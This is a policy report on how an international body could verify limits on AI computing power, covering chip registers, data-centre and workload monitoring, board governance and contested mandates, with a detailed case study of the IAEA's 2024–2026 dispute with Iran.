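# How Multilateral Verification of AI Computing Power Can Survive a Contested Mandate

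## What a verification body for AI computing power would check, and who would govern it

A verification body for AI computing power would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep to agreed limits on the use of AI chips. No such body exists, but proposals for one borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants.

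Verification means checking whether states keep an agreement, through declarations, monitoring and inspection. The verification body's mandate is its legal authority to do this, and it sets what inspectors may check, where and how. A mandate is contested when a member state disputes its scope, legality or continuation. Much of that dispute takes place on the body's governing board, where the inspected state and its allies may hold seats. Designers of a body for AI chips should probably treat such disputes as normal, since the United States and China own most of the chips and agree on little about how to govern them internationally.

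### Why limits on AI usually start with chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and specialised chips supply most of it. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to track than the data and algorithms developers also need, which anyone can copy onto a drive and carry across a border. The best chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a large training run needs many thousands of them in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those designs, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A register could therefore start by recording chips as they leave a handful of factories.

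That concentration may not last. President Trump said on 20 November that China makes chips too, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if he is right, a register based on Western export paperwork would miss every chip China makes for its own use.

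The basic unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. A training threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a developer must report a run or submit to monitoring, or above which the rules forbid the run altogether; the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The two units connect through a simple product:

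training FLOP = number of H100-equivalents × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed needs about 59 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A site with 1,000 needs about eight years, so inspectors could leave it alone unless its operator can link it to many others. The treaty would also have to specify the number format, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a state could exploit any vagueness about which operations count.

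Compute measures the size of a training effort, but two runs of equal FLOP can produce models of very different ability. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips each year, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated.

### Counting chips, watching data centres, checking workloads

To count chips, a body would give each one an identity at the factory, require the seller to report the buyer, and require owners to report every chip they transfer or scrap. Inspectors would then compare the register with what they find on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes tools of this kind for American export enforcement and sorts them by whether they establish where the chips are, who uses them, or what they are used for. Remote video inspection of data centres is among the more established tools, and it disrupts the operator mainly during setup. The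 paper presents export control as a trial run for later international agreements. However, an exporting government can threaten to stop sales, while a treaty body would need the consent of states that make their own chips.

Monitoring a data centre shows whether its chips are busy and, to some extent, what they are doing. Power meters give a crude signal, because training at scale draws a great deal of electricity for weeks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a finer method, which fingerprints the data passing through the uplink, the connection between a site's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors then need no device on each chip or server. This produces raw evidence of compute use, which someone must still compare with the operator's claims. The method does not help find compute that a state never declared. To find hidden sites,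 a verification body would depend on chip records, informants and national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and intelligence that states run for themselves.

To check declared workloads, inspectors would start with a log in which the operator lists each job and its FLOP. The simplest test is whether the declared use is plausible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests comparing it with the customer's line of business and auditing how much capacity cloud providers supply to each client. Because companies can rent computing power abroad, a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Until Washington tightened its rules in November, Chinese companies trained models in Southeast Asian data centres on advanced American chips they could not legally buy, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.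 In a stricter test, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and locks them with a cryptographic code. An inspector then picks one stretch of training at random, reruns it on a trusted machine and compares the results. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection as a mechanism, and warns that self-reporting by developers cannot replace outside oversight.

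*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need large investments in new equipment. The report also concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. Industry has called for this kind of effort. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers called on the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

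### Who decides what

Even if verification is technically feasible, rules are still needed for who may order an inspection and what happens if a state refuses one. Verification regimes usually divide such decisions among four parts. The nuclear system, known as safeguards, is the most familiar example.

| Part | What it decides | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Which activities states limit, what inspectors may check, how long the duties last and how members can change them | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's statute and each state's safeguards agreement |
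| Board | What direction to give the staff, whether a state has broken its duties, whether to pass the case on | The IAEA Board of Governors, with 35 member states |
| Secretariat | Where to send inspectors within the mandate, how to read the evidence, what to report | The IAEA's permanent staff under its director-general |
| Enforcer | Whether to impose penalties, and which | The UN Security Council |

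Suppose an operator declares 50,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors count 42,000. The secretariat asks where the other 8,000 went. The treaty determines whether the state must answer, and how soon. If the answer is poor, the director-general reports to the board, which votes on whether to issue a formal finding of non-compliance with the state's obligations. The board may then refer the case to the enforcer. If the enforcer is the Security Council, the United States and China, the two states whose chips matter most, can each veto any penalty.

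The board is a weak point in the verification body because its members are governments with allies, trade interests and elections, whereas inspectors work from evidence and the treaty text doesn't change. Much depends on the charter's default rule, which determines what happens when the board fails to decide. The rule could let inspections continue during a deadlock or stop them until a majority agrees.

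*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws two lessons from the IAEA and the OPCW. Governing bodies need strong technical expertise of their own to keep up with a fast-moving field. Offering benefits also helps persuade states to join. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and an AI body might share safe applications. A member that values those benefits has something to lose if it obstructs inspectors, although this gives the body less leverage over a state that already builds the best models itself.

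### Three ways to challenge a mandate

A government may claim that the mandate never covered the activity in question. If a treaty caps training runs, the operator of a suspect cluster can reply that the cluster only runs finished models for customers, or that it belongs to the armed forces. Military exclusions are already common in AI diplomacy. The Russian-drafted resolution that a UN committee approved in November 2026 excludes military uses, as CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Scope disputes are about wording, so a court or a technical annex can settle them if the parties accept its authority.

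States can also claim that a mandate was once valid but has expired, as Iran, Russia and China did in October 2025 about the Security Council resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal. In such cases, states usually agree on the expiry date but dispute whether a later act extended or revived the mandate. AI institutions already have short mandates. The UN General Assembly gave its scientific panel on AI three years and its Global Dialogue on AI governance only one more meeting, as participants noted in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

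A challenge is hardest to answer when a government accepts the text and the date but questions the motive, saying that inspectors are collecting trade secrets for a rival or that the board singles out one country and ignores another. No clause can disprove such an accusation, but published criteria for choosing sites and a full record of the evidence make it less persuasive. China and the United States have both already used language that they could direct at an inspectorate. In a Security Council debate in September, China's ambassador Fu Cong linked resistance to global AI rules with an attempt by major powers to keep their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", CNews reported. Trump has said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

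Durability here means the continued ability to verify. A durable body's secretariat can still establish how many chips each declared site holds, where any missing ones went and what the rest have been used for. This depends on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored items are and how their owners use them. By this definition, a regime whose legal basis has lapsed but whose monitors still run by consent is more durable than one that keeps its treaty, headquarters and budget but has no access to sites.

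Monitoring of AI compute can tolerate little delay. The 50,000-chip site described earlier can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 59 days, which is less than the gap between the IAEA board's regular sessions in November and March. If monitoring had to wait for a board vote, an operator could finish a forbidden run between two meetings, and inspectors would return to find the hardware unchanged.

### Where things stand in December 2026

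The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but have not agreed to any inspections. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of it, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and involve no verification or enforcement. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open its AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump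 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Even an incident channel is useful only if governments have information to send through it. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that in China several agencies share oversight while many of the best technical experts work in institutes with no power to demand access. A compute inspectorate would face the same gap on a larger scale, because the declarations it received would come from companies through their governments.

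The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the incident mechanism was still not operational days before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and KJZZ described the trip as producing agreements to keep talking more than concrete changes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The dispute over chips also worsened when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres three days before the meeting, and Beijing called the curbs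 economic coercion.

On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, several of them Chinese, on what the two countries might verify together. The researchers start from past cooperation and ask how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These correspond roughly to audits by people with access, technical proofs about a computation, and monitoring built into chips and data centres. They also consider how both countries could research verification tools that each side trusts. The mechanisms vary in maturity, they write, and workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.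 They stop well short of proposing a treaty or an inspectorate, and Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

States at the United Nations still disagree about who should host discussions of AI governance. The Russian draft resolution, which supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, passed the General Assembly's Second Committee by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian reports give 42. The full Assembly takes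 up the text in December. Of the states voting for or against, 58% were in favour. The draft would have failed under the two-thirds rule that many international bodies apply to important questions, even though it would not require any state to admit inspectors.

Other governments are organising in smaller groups. Brookings reported that 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and that the American-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month, wants a safety "pact" on AI. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on a Politico analysis, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude it at a leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, and an official familiar with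 the plan compared the approach to a coalition of the willing. Few people know what form the pact would take. Burnham would need both Washington and Beijing to approve it, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

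## How board disputes and war cut inspections in Iran, 2024 to 2026

The IAEA's dispute with Iran is the fullest recent example of a verification body at odds with both a state it inspects and two powerful members of its own board. Between June 2024 and September 2026 the IAEA's board passed six resolutions against Iran, each time over the objections of Russia and China. In the same period inspectors lost access to nearly every nuclear site in the country. Israel and the United States bombed several of those sites in June 2025 and again from February 2026, so separating the effects of the dispute from those of the war takes some care.

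### The road to the vote of 12 June 2025

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, obliges it to declare its nuclear material and facilities, send regular accounts of the material, and admit inspectors to check its declarations and accounts. The votes arose from a dispute over places Iran had not declared. Inspectors had found uranium particles at several of them, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy the IAEA.

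The board censured Iran on 5 June 2024 by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. In the resolution, which USIP reproduced in *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, the board stressed that Iran needed to cooperate fully and promptly on these long-standing questions. The board censured Iran again on 21 November, by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, delivered a full assessment on 31 May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA linked these places to a structured programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept unknown material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and the IAEA did not know where it went afterwards. Iran maintains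 that it never had undeclared material.

On 12 June, 19 board members voted to find Iran in non-compliance, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained, and Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote. Iran replied the same day that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade the centrifuges at its Fordow plant, DW reported. It declared the new site, near Isfahan, to the IAEA, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked that day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. Inspectors have never seen the plant and still do not know exactly where it is.

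### What the board found in 2025, and what it added in 2026

Later accounts disagree about when the board made its finding, but the resolutions show when it did. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both years.

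On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. The board postponed deciding the timing and content of any report to the Council.

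A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the board only "recalls" its 2025 finding. But it widens its account of what Iran is failing to do, expressing regret that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance, "including" by failing to give inspectors the information and access they need to check material Iran has already declared.

The board found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first strike, over questions that had been open for six years, so the war does not explain why Iran left them unanswered. Iran could plausibly blame the bombing only for its later failure to let inspectors into bombed buildings. The 2026 wording treated the old and new failures as a single continuing breach, which made it easier for Iran to blame the bombing for all of them.

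### Two wars and the Cairo arrangement

The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when Israel's attacks began. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Grossi gave safety as the reason in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), which has the most complete chronology of the period. On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the country's Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that certain conditions had been met.

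On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on a way around the law. The understanding they signed in Cairo set procedures for notifications and inspections at every declared facility, including those that had been bombed. Iran also agreed to report on the condition of the damaged sites and the material in them. When European governments moved to restore old UN sanctions in a separate dispute, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo deal, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions returned on 28 September. By 7 November the IAEA was still reminding Iran that it owed the report on the damaged sites.

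On 20 November the board voted again, adopting a resolution by 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. In the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board asked Grossi to report quarterly on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges. It also told him to resume reporting on the restored Security Council resolutions, whose validity Iran, Russia and China deny. Iran told Grossi the same day that it considered the Cairo arrangement terminated.

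Inspections of undamaged sites still continued until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, when the IAEA stopped work for a second time. From 1 to 3 June its inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the only site they reached in the reporting period. The board passed its fifth resolution on 10 June by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, and Venezuela was not allowed to take part, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026).

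On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left Iran's enriched uranium to be dealt with in a final agreement, for instance by diluting it on site while the IAEA watched. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over. These details come from Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, in a Persian text published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. According to the report, the IAEA also repeatedly announced inspections at a research reactor in Tehran and a laboratory complex nearby, but did not get into either.

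### The referral and the November meeting

The IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and the board had last reported Iran 20 years earlier, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. One member did not vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*.

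| Board vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What inspectors could reach around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Declared nuclear facilities |
| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Declared nuclear facilities |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Declared nuclear facilities, until the next day |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Undamaged facilities |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Bushehr |
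| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Nothing over the summer, then Bushehr again |

The majority stayed at 19 or 20 for four votes and rose only in 2026, when inspectors had access to almost nothing. The same three countries voted against in November, June and September, and each gain of two votes matched a fall of two in abstentions, so some abstainers seem to have switched to voting in favour. The tallies do not show which countries switched, but Chile and Peru became co-sponsors between June and September. The loss of access probably helped produce the larger majorities, but they had no visible effect in restoring it.

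Grossi briefed the Security Council on 27 October and asked Iran for immediate access, as Al-Monitor reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He also suggested returning to the Cairo arrangement. In his November report he proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and said the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This reflects the limits of what inspectors can check and is not evidence that Iran is building a weapon.

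When the board met on 19 November, neither Iran nor the Western powers had changed position since September. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

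### The case for the referral

The four Western sponsors presented the referral as a duty the board had put off for too long. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. On this reading, the only real decision was the finding of non-compliance in June 2025, and the board had been delaying its report ever since. In their joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors went through the board's meetings and counted how often it had given Iran more time. They called the new resolution narrow and technical.

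Article III.B.4 of the statute gave them a second ground. Under it, the IAEA notifies the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, even without proof of a breach. The board had already found in 2025 that Grossi's inability to vouch for Iran's programme raised such questions.

On the war, the sponsors argued that no party can suspend the safeguards agreement on its own. In a separate statement that month, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they said that the IAEA saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the damaged facilities and could return at short notice.

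The statute's wording strongly supports the argument that reporting was compulsory, but the board's conduct weakens it. If reporting was compulsory, the board breached its statute for 15 months, and the sponsors had supported the delay because they hoped for a deal. If the majority can postpone reporting until diplomacy fails, reporting looks much like a choice, and Iran could reasonably say that the date was political.

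### The case against it

Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 covers duties that have become impossible to perform, and Article 62 covers a fundamental change in the circumstances on which the parties based their consent. Najafi said Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not carry them out under attack. His best evidence was that the IAEA had stopped work and decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety before Iran's law suspending cooperation took effect.

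Iran developed the point in an explanatory note, which Tabnak also published. The safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. The committee that drafted the standard text foresaw that a war might leave an agreement in force formally but not in practice. Iran said Article 68, which requires special reports after unusual events, was never meant for a bombing campaign. It said the Cairo arrangement was designed to fill this gap and that the Europeans wrecked it by pushing through the November 2025 resolution.

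International courts have made such pleas hard to win. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both when Hungary used them to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube. Iran also has to explain why its president signed a law suspending cooperation if cooperating was impossible. Still, the argument has force for the bombed sites as long as the threat of attack is real. It was real days before the referral, when Trump said the United States "may hit" Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz, "very soon", Mint reported.

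Najafi's other legal objection was weaker. He argued that a finding of non-compliance needs credible evidence of a breach, and that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even one gram. But Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the board act when the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion. If the board needed proof of diversion, a state could escape any finding by making sure that inspectors saw too little to prove it.

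On the day of the vote, China, Russia and Iran issued a joint statement, which Iran's mission in Vienna published as *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026). It contains two legal claims that press reports treated as one. The more developed claim is that the Security Council's 2015 resolution on the nuclear deal expired in full on 18 October 2025, so the attempt to restore older UN sanctions resolutions was void and Grossi had no authority to report on them. The three governments also say that the referral "lacks a legal basis", but they support this with much less argument. They say that the 2025 finding was politically motivated and paved the way for the attacks, and that referring it would make matters worse. Even if they are right about the expired resolution, the referral rests on the IAEA's statute and a 1974 safeguards agreement, neither of which expired in 2025.

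Russia made a better case in June. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Ulyanov (2026) accepted that the safeguards agreement is legally binding but said that it does not regulate an emergency of this kind. He said that before June 2025 the IAEA had all the access it needed to declared facilities, and that the governments now demanding access had attacked those facilities or abetted the attack. He added that Grossi had not asked the board for any extraordinary step. He also said that board resolutions had never improved matters, and that Israel had used one to justify its strikes and another had undone the Cairo arrangement. His argument is more about prudence than law, and the record gives it some support.

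### How the erosion showed from outside

The IAEA's public documents showed the inspection regime weakening as it happened. The stages overlapped, and some began years before the censures of 2024. In February 2021, for example, Iran stopped giving the IAEA early design information for new facilities. Iran said that providing it was voluntary under the 2015 deal, but the IAEA regards it as a legal obligation.

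| Stage | When it appeared in Iran | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority disputed | From 2021 over design information; from October 2025 over UN resolutions | Members object in writing to the legal basis of a report, or even to the title of an agenda item |
| Vote split | June 2020 onwards | The board decides by vote instead of consensus, and the same powers vote against each time |
| Access withheld | After the June 2025 strikes | The director-general lists inspections that he requested and could not carry out |
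| Continuity of knowledge lost | From June 2025 at the bombed sites | The figure for the stockpile keeps an old date |
| Referral expected to stall | September 2026 | States with a veto reject the referral before it reaches the Council |

The stockpile figure is the most informative of these signs. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. By the IAEA's measure, the total would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Seventeen months later, officials and reporters were still using the 440.9 kg figure because nobody had a newer one. Grossi reported in June 2026 that the IAEA could say nothing about the stockpile's current size, composition or location. The agency had only commercial satellite images of vehicles moving regularly around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan,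 where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium.

A register of AI chips could become outdated in the same way. Recounting the chips would not reveal what they had been used for in the meantime, because a processor carries no physical trace of the models it has trained. In 17 months, the 50,000-chip site described earlier could finish eight training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

The referral was unlikely from the start to lead to penalties because Russia and China can veto them in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In 2006, the Council responded to a similar report by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear work, and then imposed sanctions. The prospects are different now because relations among the great powers have changed, and a larger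 majority on the board in Vienna could not make up for that.

### How much of the loss the war explains

The war stopped the inspections and probably caused most of the lost access. The political dispute better explains why nobody managed to restore that access.

Before the bombing, Iran kept its declared facilities open to inspectors despite years of censures, but it restricted other monitoring. It shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and in June 2022 it responded to a board resolution by removing 27 surveillance cameras that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 deal. On 12 June 2025, Iran responded to the board's most serious vote in two decades by expanding its programme, but it was still willing to let inspectors see the expansion. That evening, hours after the vote, the IAEA still expected to inspect a new enrichment plant the next day.

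Iran's undamaged sites offer a rough test of whether hostile votes are enough to end inspections. The strikes of June 2025 left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged. Iran cancelled the Cairo arrangement after the resolution of November 2025, but according to Ulyanov, the IAEA's report for the March 2026 meeting showed that inspectors had been able to work at every facility the strikes had not hit. In June, the Western sponsors complained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) of repeated delays at declared facilities other than Bushehr. Even so, access to the undamaged sites survived the vote and collapsed only after the attacks of 28 February 2026.

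Iran's limits on inspectors were at least partly a choice, not only a response to danger. Iran reported several attacks on the grounds of the Bushehr nuclear power plant in March and April 2026, and the IAEA saw from satellite images that a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been damaged. Iran still admitted inspectors to the plant, which Russia built and supplies with fuel, in June, September and October, but kept them away from a research reactor in Tehran. In September, Grossi complained that Iran was tying cooperation to a wider political agreement.

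Iran could send a written account of where its uranium is by diplomatic post, without inspectors needing safe passage into bombed tunnels, but it says wartime security prevents it from preparing one. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan enrichment plant at the offices of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, to avoid a site visit. The second war began ten days later, and it is impossible to know whether Iran would have agreed.

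The Cairo arrangement was the only agreed way for inspectors to return to the bombed sites. Iran threatened to drop it over the UN sanctions in September 2025 and did drop it over the board's vote in November, so the political dispute directly harmed inspections. It is less clear that delaying the vote would have saved the arrangement. Iran had gone more than two months without delivering the report it promised in Cairo, and the resolution's sponsors could reasonably doubt that it ever would.

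Iran and Russia also argue that the votes helped to cause the wars, in which case there would be no point in treating the votes and the wars separately. Israel struck a day after the non-compliance finding, and Mint noted that the 2026 war began a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The timing does not show that either attack would not have happened without the IAEA's documents, and the June 2025 resolution backed a diplomatic solution. But Iran now treats reporting to the IAEA as a military risk. In its explanatory note, it accused Grossi of publishing confidential details about the nature and location of its nuclear stocks while its enemies were looking for that information. A government that expects its declarations to be used to choose targets has a reason to withhold them, whatever the board's majority decides.

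## Writing a mandate that can be updated without being reopened

The IAEA's finding against Iran in June 2025 concerned material that Iran had never declared. Governments have argued for more than thirty years over the agency's right to look for such material, in a dispute that goes back to a text they negotiated in 1970 and 1971. Anyone drafting a mandate for AI chips will face the same difficulty. If the mandate lists only what inspectors may check, new technology will soon make it outdated, but a broader mandate lets a government say later that it never agreed to what the inspectors are doing. Reopening the treaty to fix either problem lets every member bargain over everything else in it.

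### Correct declarations and complete ones

The text is the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, which Iran and most other states without nuclear weapons have adopted almost word for word. It gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in "all" of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The procedures in the second part of the agreement deal mostly with material the state has reported.

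A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if nothing is missing from it. If an operator declares 42,000 chips and has exactly that many on site, the declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the operator keeps another 8,000 in an unlisted building.

For two decades the IAEA mainly checked whether states' declarations were correct. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) shows that the wording of the agency's annual verdict barely changed from 1979 onwards. For 1990, the agency again considered it reasonable to conclude that material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors acting under a Security Council resolution found that Iraq had secretly been enriching uranium by several methods and separating small amounts of plutonium. By one estimate, Iraq could have had a weapon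 by autumn 1993. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites all along. In its next annual report, the agency admitted that a state could break its safeguards agreement undetected, particularly at undeclared sites.

The IAEA's members then adopted the wider reading of the agreement case by case, without asking any state to sign anything. Rockwood lists the decisions in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In September 1991 the board and the General Conference, in which all members sit, asked the director-general to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed, in a summary by its chairman, that the agency could make sure all material was under safeguards. A year later the board called checks on the completeness of North Korea's first report essential, and in 1995 it made the principle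 general.

The secretariat also wanted new powers and sorted its proposals by whether the existing agreements already allowed them. The board let it go ahead with the permitted measures in June 1995. The rest became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol gives inspectors information about its whole nuclear fuel cycle and routine access to many more places. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA head of verification policy coordination, told Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026) that the negotiations took about eighteen months and that governments, citing sovereignty, refused some of what the agency had asked for.

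Each state consents to the protocol separately, so it is hard to call the protocol overreach, but any state can decline it. About 140 states have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for two limited periods and never ratified it. An AI treaty that left its stronger inspection powers to a later protocol would probably also get wide membership, with gaps where inspectors most need access.

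### The fight over the state-level concept

Under the state-level concept, the IAEA plans inspections around a country's whole nuclear programme instead of running the same checklist at every facility. Analysts identify the technical routes by which the country could obtain weapons material, and inspectors concentrate on the most important steps. For example, if the agency is satisfied that a country has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, it can visit an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times.

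The agency started working this way in Australia in 2001, and the board took note of a framework for it in 2002. The secretariat began using the name in 2004. No one seriously challenged the practice until June 2012. Mayhew traces part of the trouble to a 2010 speech in which Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards, called for further developing the agency's approach. Diplomats mistook an existing practice for a new one, and the secretariat was planning to extend it to every state.

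Russia led the opposition. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, pieced its objections together from conversations in Vienna and elsewhere:

- The IAEA applied double standards. It had punished Iran for unreported work but made no finding against South Korea, which had secretly enriched uranium with a laser.
- Nobody had listed the "state-specific factors" that would shape inspections, so judgements could be subjective.
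- The agency might use the concept to get Additional Protocol powers in states that had not accepted the protocol.
- Governments could steer the agency by feeding it intelligence about their rivals.
- The board, not the secretariat, should decide how safeguards develop.

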